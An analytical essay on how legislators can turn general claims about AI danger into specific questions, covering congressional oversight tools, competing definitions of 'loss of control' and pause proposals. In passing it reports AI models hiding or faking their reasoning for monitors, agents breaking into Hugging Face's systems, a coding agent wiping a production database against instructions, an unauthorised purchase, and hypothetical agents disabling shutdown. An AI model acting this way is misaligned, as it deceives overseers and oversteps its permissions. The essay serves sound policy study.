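# Turning General Claims About AI Danger into Specific Questions in Legislative Hearings

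## The two claims and the hearings in which they are made

Legislators who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to say either that it is out of control or that it needs to be slowed down. Both are general claims, meaning statements about AI as a whole that name no system, behaviour, measure or threshold. A specific question is about a particular system, use of a system or experiment, and a stated record or measurement would answer it. Legislative hearings produce both general claims and specific questions. A committee hears warnings from people who build, test or study AI and questions them, and their answers provide many of the facts the committee will have when it writes a law.

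Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the language of the first claim on 25 July 2023, when he opened a hearing of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" held people's attention. According to the transcript, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he asked for a new agency whose work would include investing in countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". His two examples were an AI device programmed, in effect, to resist being turned off, and an AI's decision to begin a nuclear response to an attack that had not happened.

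The examples are more useful than the phrase, because each describes a behaviour that somebody could look for. But Blumenthal presented them as potential dangers and attached neither to an existing system. The week before, leading AI companies had made a set of safety commitments at the White House. He called these "unspecific and unenforceable", because on some of the most serious issues the companies had promised only to give the problem their attention. He wanted the hearing to "go from general principles to specific recommendations". One witness, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went some way towards that by describing a six-month study with biosecurity experts. It found that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". A senator could then have asked which tools, which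 steps and how often.

Three years later the vocabulary had hardly changed. When Congress returned from recess in September 2026, it faced warnings that AI could spin "dangerously out of control" (eNCA, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*, 2026). Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that some of these warnings came from Anthropic insiders. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that AI chief executives appeared to agree on regulation, while Congress had not agreed on what to do.

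On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests", and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Mills named no model version, test or failure rate. The detail that came closest to being checkable was the sources' description of models that hid their reasoning, or wrote out a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so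 hurt the company.

Senators responded almost at once, and Mills (2026) collected their statements the next day in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Bernie Sanders of Vermont made both general claims, saying that the people creating AI feared that it "could soon escape their own control" and that Congress must "pause advanced AI development NOW". Brian Schatz of Hawaii thought it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the subject until next year. The title's phrase about flashing red lights came from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Mark Kelly of Arizona came closest to proposing something a legislature could enact when he asked for "independent examiners in these companies", but he didn't specify what they would examine. If the sources were right, the two companies have records of those internal tests, but none of the four senators asked to see them in the statements Mills quoted.

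Asking for them requires a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). A deployment is a model put to use in a particular setting, with particular tools and permissions. A model can be deployed inside the company that built it without ever being available to the public. An evaluation is a test, run under stated conditions, of what a model can do or tends to do. The "internal tests" in the Axios story are evaluations, so a reader who wants to know what they showed has to ask which model was tested, with which tools, and under which conditions.

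### Vague is not the same as false

At a council meeting, one resident might say "this road is dangerous" and another might ask "how many injury crashes happened at this junction last year?" Two neighbours can argue about the first remark for years, because one is thinking of speeding lorries and the other of a blind bend, and nothing obliges them to settle on either. The question can be settled quickly because it specifies a place, a period and a kind of event, and somebody keeps the record. A claim has operational meaning when people who disagree about it can agree on which observations would show it true or false, and the first resident's remark, as it stands, doesn't meet that test.

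The road may still be dangerous. A junction that opened last month could be the worst in town and have almost no crash record. But the first remark doesn't help the highway engineer decide whether to lower the speed limit or cut back a hedge, and it gives her no way to find out afterwards whether the change worked. "AI is out of control" presents a regulator with the same problem. It could be true, and the people who say it could have good reasons, but it contains nothing the regulator can check.

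The claims are also different kinds of statement. The Congressional Research Service uses scholar Kenneth Lowande's classification of oversight conclusions, which separates findings of fact about the past, judgments on past events, predictions and recommendations. "AI is out of control" is phrased as a finding. Sanders's version, in which AI "could soon escape", is a prediction. No record of past events can confirm a prediction outright, so a committee can only examine the present conditions on which it rests. "AI needs to be slowed down" is a recommendation. It depends on a finding or prediction that the speaker may not have stated, and a listener must identify that before testing the recommendation.

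### How a legislature finds things out

Members of Congress can ask questions in several ways, which differ considerably in force. The main guide to these methods is the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), first published in 1978. It deals mostly with oversight of government agencies, but its lessons generally apply to private companies too.

| Tool | Who may use it | Can it compel an answer? |
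|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member, or a committee | No |
| Briefing (a private session for members or staff) | Any member or committee, on request | No |
| Roundtable (an informal group discussion) | Usually a committee or subcommittee, by invitation | No |
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee | Only if a subpoena backs the invitation |
| Question for the record (a written question after a hearing) | Members of the committee that held the hearing | Not without a subpoena |
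| Subpoena (a legally binding demand for testimony or documents) | A committee or subcommittee to which its chamber has given the power | Yes, subject to legal privileges and to enforcement |

Committees do most of their investigative work through the methods in the upper rows. The Congressional Research Service calls informal contacts and voluntary compliance the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations, and committees generally try them first because they are quicker. But as the Supreme Court observed in 1927, mere requests often fail, and volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

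A roundtable shows how much the wording of a question matters when nobody is under compulsion. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held one on AI with executives and academics, and *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) records some of the exchanges. Representative Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should seriously fund safety research. This was a fair reply to Crane's question, but it gave the subcommittee only an opinion. Other members raised narrower concerns. James Walkinshaw of Virginia was alarmed that federal workers might be feeding sensitive government data to chatbots. An agency could check this in its own logs,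 if it keeps them.

Hearings are more formal, and many committees put witnesses under oath, but people invited to testify can decline. On 30 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on hacking by "rogue" AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined; the company said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. Five witnesses took the oath. They came from two organisations that test AI models, a law school, the company Dragos and a group called the AI Futures Project. Senators could therefore ask well-informed outsiders about the risks, but no developer was there to answer questions about its own records.

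After a hearing, members can send witnesses the questions they had no time to ask. The written answers may go into the printed record, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in its account of Senate testimony. This process suits technical matters, because a witness can check a figure before giving it, but it is slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Majority Questions for the Record* (2023) contains replies that the service submitted on 30 May to a House subcommittee that had questioned its director on 26 April.

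Only a subpoena legally requires a response, and an individual member cannot issue one. In the House, the great majority of committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, usually after notifying or consulting the senior member of the other party. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without that member's consent. Hawley's panel on rogue agents is a subcommittee of the same committee, so the parent committee's chair had a means of compelling Altman that most Senate chairs lack. A temporary select committee, such as the one proposed to the Senate and described in the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), has subpoena power only if the resolution that creates it grants that power.

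A subpoena is binding, but its enforcement is uncertain. Either chamber can refer a person who wilfully defies one for criminal prosecution, and a conviction carries up to a year in prison. However, the executive branch decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction doesn't necessarily produce the documents. A civil suit can produce them, because a court can order compliance. The Senate approved such a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care during the 2023–2024 Congress. Each chamber can also arrest and detain people itself, but neither appears to have used this power since the 1930s.

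A court will uphold a contempt charge only if the committee's demand was pertinent to the matter under inquiry, so someone must have stated what that matter was. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court listed sources that could identify it, including the resolution that authorised the inquiry and the remarks of the committee's chair. The Congressional Research Service therefore treats the chair's opening statement as a way to establish that later questions are pertinent. Pertinence is harder to establish when the chair announces an inquiry into whether AI is out of control than when the chair announces an inquiry into a particular company's tests of a particular model.

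The law against lying to Congress is another reason to ask for precise answers. Knowingly giving false information in a committee's investigation is a crime, even if the person wasn't under oath, and carries up to five years in prison. This means that even if a company may ignore a committee's letter, it can't legally lie in reply. But an answer has to be definite before anyone can show it to be false. Atkinson's reply to Crane is too indefinite for a prosecution, whatever happens, while a statement that a model never left its test environment between two dates could be proved false.

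A committee can still start without knowing exactly what it wants. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) the Supreme Court accepted a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation because the investigators could not have known precisely which records it kept. The Watergate inquiry could not have asked for its best evidence, the White House tapes, by name on the first day. John Dean, a White House adviser, raised the possibility of a taping system in testimony, committee staff followed it up, and a second official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed it.

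### The case against the two sentences

This leads to the argument that vague framings make regulation unworkable. A regulator compares what a company did with what a rule required. If the rule only repeats the general claim and forbids AI that is "out of control", the company and the regulator can interpret it differently, and no record will settle who is right. On this view, the problem begins in the hearing, because a committee that asks general questions gets general answers and then has no measurements to use when it drafts a narrower rule.

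The argument is plausible but not obviously right. At Hawley's hearing Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Roll Call reported that Hawley's own proposal would make AI firms liable for "reckless" design, a standard with no numerical threshold. A broad standard like this can work for a court, which judges one company's conduct after the fact, but an inspector who has to act before anything goes wrong needs to know what to look for. General alarm also gets attention that test results may not. Four senators called for action within about a day of a story that contained no figures about any model's behaviour.

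Most of the evidence on how such questions fare comes from the United States, because it has the fullest public record of them. Senate committees usually publish their hearing transcripts, often with written statements and later answers attached, and Congress can subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic. The record also includes the questions lawmakers asked OpenAI after an incident in July 2026.

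## What "AI is out of control" leaves open

Suppose a senator asks a witness whether AI is out of control. The witness has to decide whether "AI" means one model, every frontier model or the whole industry. The control could belong to an engineer, a company or a government, and it could be over the software itself or something the software affects, such as an electricity grid. The question also doesn't specify how much control has been lost, for how long, or whether anyone can regain it. Two honest witnesses could interpret the question differently and give opposite answers.

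Some speakers supply a few of these details. Blumenthal's example of a device that resists being turned off specifies a kind of system and implies that the missing control is the operator's ability to turn it off. Sanders meant control by the people creating AI, but he didn't specify a system.

Policy documents call the same worry "loss of control". The term now appears in a California statute, a European code of practice and a bill before the US Senate, so its meaning has begun to matter in law. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, separates two meanings. A system may stop following the rules or intentions people have set for it, or people may lose the ability to manage it. A lift that keeps stopping at the wrong floor fits only the first meaning if the caretaker can still switch it off. A lift with a broken emergency stop fits the second, even if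 it runs perfectly for years, because nobody could halt it if something went wrong. Official definitions of loss of control differ partly because some cover the first meaning and others require something closer to the second.

### How the definitions differ

In a review for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the definition of "loss of control". Some definitions require AI that is more intelligent than humans, or superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Under the stricter definitions, nothing today's agents do counts as loss of control until such a system exists.

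Some definitions refer to control and others to oversight, and a person can have one without the other. An engineer may watch an agent's commands on a screen but be too slow to stop them. Another may leave an agent unwatched overnight, although it would halt at once if she told it to. Stix and colleagues also looked for a ready-made meaning in other industries and didn't find one. Even within aviation, people use the term both for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path and for a remote pilot who cannot command a drone, much the same split as between the two lifts.

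Definitions also differ on whether a loss of control has to be permanent or nearly so. Stix and colleagues compared two definitions negotiated by large groups of experts and officials. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, covers the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the rest of the passage, which lists possible causes including deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The passage does not require the loss to last. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used a stricter definition, which required AI systems to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining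 control".

Stix and colleagues describe an incident in which an AI coding system wiped an entire production database (the live data a service runs on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. On a literal reading of the Code, this was a loss of control because nobody could reliably direct the system, but under the Safety Report's definition it wasn't, because people could easily regain control.

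Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters intended the literal reading. They point out that the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The deletion of one database meets neither condition. Their other argument is weaker. They note that all the concrete scenarios in the research literature describe much larger harms, but people who write scenarios about AI tend to write about disasters, so the absence of small incidents is weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

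The Safety Report's definition has since changed. Stix and colleagues had noticed that the phrase "no clear path" left unclear whether a case would count if recovery was possible but very difficult and expensive. Such a case counts under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new edition also distinguishes these scenarios from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, which it treats as reliability problems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition for planning emergency responses, on the ground that catastrophes need different treatment from other incidents. Its framework rests on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". This distinction is sensible because responders can prepare for an expensive recovery, but where recovery would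 be impossible they can only try to prevent the loss of control.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", and its definition includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The Safety Report's section on loss of control covers only the active kind. The Singapore definition could apply to a benefits office that handed its decisions to an AI system and, years later, no longer had anyone who could review them, even though the system had never resisted anybody.

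A United Nations panel has moved back towards the European wording. In September 2026 it published an assessment of an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), loss of control means that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Although Bengio co-chairs this panel, its definition and the Safety Report's can lead to different conclusions about the same event. People halted the agents, so the incident seems to fall outside the Safety Report's definition, but the panel's could cover the time before they did. The panel itself claimed less, presenting the incident in the summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing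 Human Control*, as a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

| Definition | Who loses control | What they lose | Must control be hard to regain? |
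|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Everyone | Control of one or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes: "no clear path" |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | Control of one or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes: "extremely costly or impossible" |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Humans | Control of advanced AI systems, whether people cede it or the systems undermine it | Yes: "no clear path" |
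| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans | The ability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | The developer | The ability to reliably predict or steer the system | No |

The second column matters, for example, when thieves steal a model and run it for their own purposes. The developer can no longer steer the model, so the developer's definition appears to apply. Under the Safety Report's definition, the model is not out of control, because the thieves control it. A witness from the company could truthfully answer yes or no, depending on which definition the senator had in mind.

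### How severe, and how hard to stop

Since no single definition would do, Stix and colleagues tried to sort losses of control by degree, placing scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

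To find scenarios, the researchers went through 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. Forty scenarios fit at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for the researchers to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others involve engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and manipulation of people.

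The researchers then converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, multiplying the damage by ten adds about seven points. Extinction, which they price at $550 trillion, scores 100. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. They set a lower boundary at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That figure is the loss at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

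This gave them three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers harm below the $1.4 billion line that people can easily contain. The deleted database belongs here. So does a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's consent, when the user had only told it to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take the systems offline and recover slowly.
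- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, which is the most useful part of the scheme for a committee. A senator who has read about a deleted database can ask whether anybody expects something worse, and how much worse, without first agreeing that AI is out of control.

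The numbers are much weaker than the categories. The researchers describe the boundaries as inexact and the upper one as illustrative, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. They had to roughly calculate the cost of half the scenarios themselves, and they acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to price. The most serious limit is that they had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate on both axes. Each scenario's two scores are therefore equal, and all the points lie on a diagonal.

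An incident can easily be severe without being persistent, though, or the reverse. A program that copies itself around the internet might do trivial damage but be almost impossible to remove, while an agent that wipes a hospital's records might stop as soon as someone tells it to. These cases call for different precautions. The axes could in principle separate them, but the published graph has no example of either.

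A scheme based on cost also has trouble classifying an agent that evades its controls but does no damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes into account both the condition of the controls and the harm. Its Level 5 combines a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" with large-scale harm and few options for containing it.

### Control over what, and by whom

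Most of these definitions treat control as something people have over an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this overlooks what people want control for. Its example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and winning a lottery once is not control, because no honest player can win reliably.

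On their account, control has four requirements. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to clear old files from a shared drive. The firm must be able to set and change goals, for example by cancelling the job when an auditor asks the firm to keep everything. It also needs a working control loop, in which someone or something senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. If the firm receives the agent's activity log only at the end of the day, the loop fails at sensing, however good the staff's judgment.

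The next requirement is "requisite variety", W. Ross Ashby's term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the surroundings produce. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. At the accounting firm, an employee who has to approve each deletion by hand will lack it if the agent proposes thousands an hour. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, so a backup tool that nobody has switched on doesn't help. Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole. An agent that aims to free as much space as possible may delete the largest files when the firm wanted to delete the oldest.

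People can lose control without an AI system taking it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which lose some control because they cannot examine it all. They therefore conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause loss of control, and that the potential for it has existed for a long time.

They also find that control depends on who holds it and at what level. If the agent deletes current accounts, the employee supervising it has lost control of that task. But if the firm restores everything from a backup within an hour and still meets its deadlines, it remains in control at a higher level. A client whose tax return was due in that hour may disagree that the firm was in control.

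The dispute over the Hugging Face incident has already raised the question of who holds control. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They see a failure of corporate oversight, and they fear that talk of "loss of control" will push aside established rules on corporate liability. The panel did address the company's part in the incident. In its announcement, it named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it called the agents' tendency to adopt their own goals the graver concern. A company can lack control over its agents while the public lacks control over the company, but the two problems need different remedies. A committee that doesn't specify whose control it is asking about may hear a great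 deal about one problem and legislate for the other.

Chin and colleagues' framework is better suited to an investigation than to a statute. Its four requirements help an investigator find where something went wrong, but the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" in the definition depend on context. For a piece of computer equipment, "reliably" might mean working within its operating conditions 95 per cent of the time. A legislator would have to choose the equivalent figure for an AI agent. The definition is also broad. Almost any disappointment with AI involves somebody failing to achieve a goal, so "AI is out of control" would be true for someone nearly every day.

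### Three malfunctions under one bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause "adverse AI incidents". One kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines in seven lettered parts, and an AI system has to meet only one of them.

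Three invented malfunctions show how much "AI is out of control" can cover. A retailer tells its customer-service chatbot to write in plain sentences, and the chatbot uses bullet points. An accounting firm tells its agent to delete only files more than seven years old, and the agent deletes this year's accounts. An engineer orders an agent to stop, and the agent disables the stop command and carries on.

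| Part of the definition | Chatbot uses bullet points | Agent deletes the wrong files | Agent resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Acts contrary to its instruction or programming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (B) Deviates from rules that people have established | Yes, if the instruction is a rule | Yes, if the age limit is a rule | Yes, if the order is a rule |
| (C) Alters rules or safety constraints without authorisation | No | No | Yes |
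| (D) Operates beyond its intended scope | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| (E) Pursues goals other than the intended ones | Doubtful | Depends on why it happened | Probably |
| (F) Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | No | No | Yes |
| (G) Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | No | No | Not on these facts |

Part (A) appears to cover all three. The chatbot could fall outside it only because the instruction must come from "human designers or operators", and the bill doesn't define an operator. A retailer that runs a chatbot is surely an operator, but a customer who types a request into it may not be. Part (A) could also cover some good behaviour. It refers to "instruction or programming", so a chatbot that refuses an operator's instruction to help with a fraud has acted contrary to the instruction, even if its developer trained it to refuse.

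In the printed bill, the phrase "harmful to humanity" is inside part (G) of the definition, and parts (A) to (F) are complete without it. The drafters could have made harm a condition of every part by putting it in the opening words, which govern all seven. The layout therefore suggests that only part (G) requires harm to humanity. If every part required it, the bullet points would be ruled out.

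However, part (G) begins with "otherwise", which could imply that the six parts before it are also examples of unpredictable and harmful behaviour. The bill's list of adverse incidents also includes threats to critical infrastructure and weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries, and a misplaced bullet point seems too minor to belong with them. Stix and colleagues quote the definition as one sentence without the letters, which could make it easier to read the closing words as applying to everything before them.

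Neither reading is satisfactory, because both put the agent that disabled its own stop command in the same category as the chatbot. If harm to humanity matters only in part (G), all three malfunctions are loss-of-control scenarios. If it matters throughout, none of them is, because none has harmed humanity. The bill does have another way to separate the two, since it treats "scheming behavior" as a different kind of adverse incident. It defines this as behaviour to deceive designers or operators, including attempts to subvert shutdown mechanisms, and doesn't require harm. The agent probably meets this definition and the chatbot doesn't.

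### Early warnings and false alarms

Supporters of the bill can reply that a wide definition suits collecting information. Hawley said that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to FedScoop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies catastrophic risks from AI, and its *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the "situational awareness" the bill would provide. The bill fines companies that refuse to take part or that deploy a system without doing so. It doesn't fine them for having a loss-of-control scenario, so an unimportant entry in the data costs a company much less than it would under a rule that punished every such scenario.

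There are also good reasons to look for small incidents. If the definition required catastrophic harm, nothing would count as loss of control until the catastrophe happened. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Stix and colleagues' definition excludes deviations, but they accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", and that people may not be able to identify the moment when they lost control.

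The present evidence strengthens this case. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They rated the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is small. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real deployments, and reports of minor incidents could help most with that question. The studies covered only models released up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

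The assessment also shows that a more specific term can still be vague. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", partly because a model may have memorised facts about itself without understanding them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and it calls this situational awareness too. It defines the term by a model's observable outputs and their effects, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the model understands anything. A committee that replaced "out of control" with "situationally aware" would still have to say which sense it meant.

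But a wide definition produces false alarms. Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" over lesser events could make people dismiss loss of control as remote and speculative. Uuk and colleagues oppose both dismissal and short-term alarm, and advise regulators with limited resources not to neglect risks with stronger evidence.

Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day, ignores an instruction in one task out of a thousand, and resists shutdown in one out of ten million. In ten days it would produce about 10,000 incidents under part (A) and one under part (F). An official who received them all unsorted would probably miss the one that mattered. A combined rate wouldn't help, because nearly every model sometimes ignores an instruction. Over enough tasks, the likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario" would approach 100 per cent for nearly all of them, and Congress couldn't use the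 figure to tell a model that resists shutdown from one that only ignores instructions.

The early-warning argument therefore justifies collecting reports of small incidents, but not counting them together. The Department of Energy could instead report results separately for each of the bill's lettered parts. A rise in the results for part (F) from one model to the next would then be a warning that a committee could act on, even if minor incidents, such as chatbots using bullet points, remained common.

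## What "AI needs to be slowed down" leaves open

Anyone who wants to act on the claim that "AI needs to be slowed down" has to decide what quantity to slow, by how much and against what baseline. They also have to decide whom the rule binds, how long it lasts and what would end it. Sanders's demand that Congress "pause advanced AI development NOW" gave a starting date and, in effect, called for a complete stop, but it didn't specify which development counts as advanced or when it could resume.

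The baseline is the easiest of these to forget. A company that promises to wait a month before using a new model hasn't slowed down if its safety tests were going to take a month anyway. The group matters because the companies compete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described growing acceptance in the industry that it might soon have to slow down, though no company could do so alone without losing ground to competitors. A ban, such as the one in the title of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, needs a limit that nobody may exceed, while a slowdown needs both a limit and a rate.

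### What there is to slow

The policy term for slowing AI down is pacing, which means deliberately delaying the development or use of AI above a stated level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. One reason is that pacing could be defined in terms of several different quantities.

Compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models, is an obvious thing to limit. An auditor can count chips and hours. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so capability can rise even when compute is held steady. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that such efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Data-centre construction is even easier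 to observe, but stopping it reduces only the compute that companies will have in future.

Release dates are public, and the US government has already delayed some. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. While customers wait, a company can still use a model internally to help build the next one.

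A capability score comes closer to measuring what worries people. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Nobody can score a model before it is trained, which is a disadvantage for a regulator.

The remaining candidate is the use of AI to do AI research, often called recursive self-improvement. Many proposals now focus on it because a model that speeds up work on its successor could make every later step faster. It is also the hardest candidate to define. A rule has to draw a line somewhere between AI models writing code that filters training data, which companies have let them do for years, and a model building its successor with no human involved.

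### The open letter and the moratorium

In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quotes the letter's main demand in its findings. The signers wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The quoted passage specifies who should pause, the baseline and a minimum duration, but not how to measure power or what event would end the pause.

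Even with today's index, the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply. Epoch AI scores the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version at 121.9. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released the following February, scores 126.5. That is well above the June version but only 0.3 points above the March version, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty.

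The same scores show why a baseline matters. In the eleven months after GPT-4's release, no new model in Epoch's table beat GPT-4's original score, so a six-month ban on *releasing* stronger models would not have delayed any model in the table. The signers asked for a ban on *training* them, which could have delayed some 2024 models, but release dates can't show by how much.

Sanders introduced his own bill on 25 March 2026, some months before he asked for a pause in a letter of August 2026. It would stop companies from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an "artificial intelligence data center". The bill defines this as buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The site must also meet one of two tests:

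- companies use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"; or
- its maximum rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

Twenty megawatts is enough for a thousand racks at 20 kilowatts each, before allowing for cooling. An engineer could use drawings and electricity contracts to check whether a site meets the capacity test. But capacity is an imperfect, measurable stand-in for what legislators care about. A weather service's liquid-cooled supercomputer could meet the test, while an AI company's 19-megawatt site would not. The "at scale" test would probably cover the smaller site, which is a good reason to keep a vague test beside a precise one. However, the bill doesn't define "at scale", so a university with a 2-megawatt cluster couldn't tell from the text whether it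 was free to expand.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and one of those laws expressly ended it. Some of the conditions would be very hard to verify, such as the one that federal reviewers ensure AI products do not threaten "the future of humanity". But the requirement that Congress expressly end the moratorium would make it clear whether it was over. The Secretary of Energy could use subpoenas, written questions and inspections to check compliance.

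So the bill is fairly enforceable. Its weakness as a way to slow AI is what it limits, because companies could keep training stronger models in their existing data centres.

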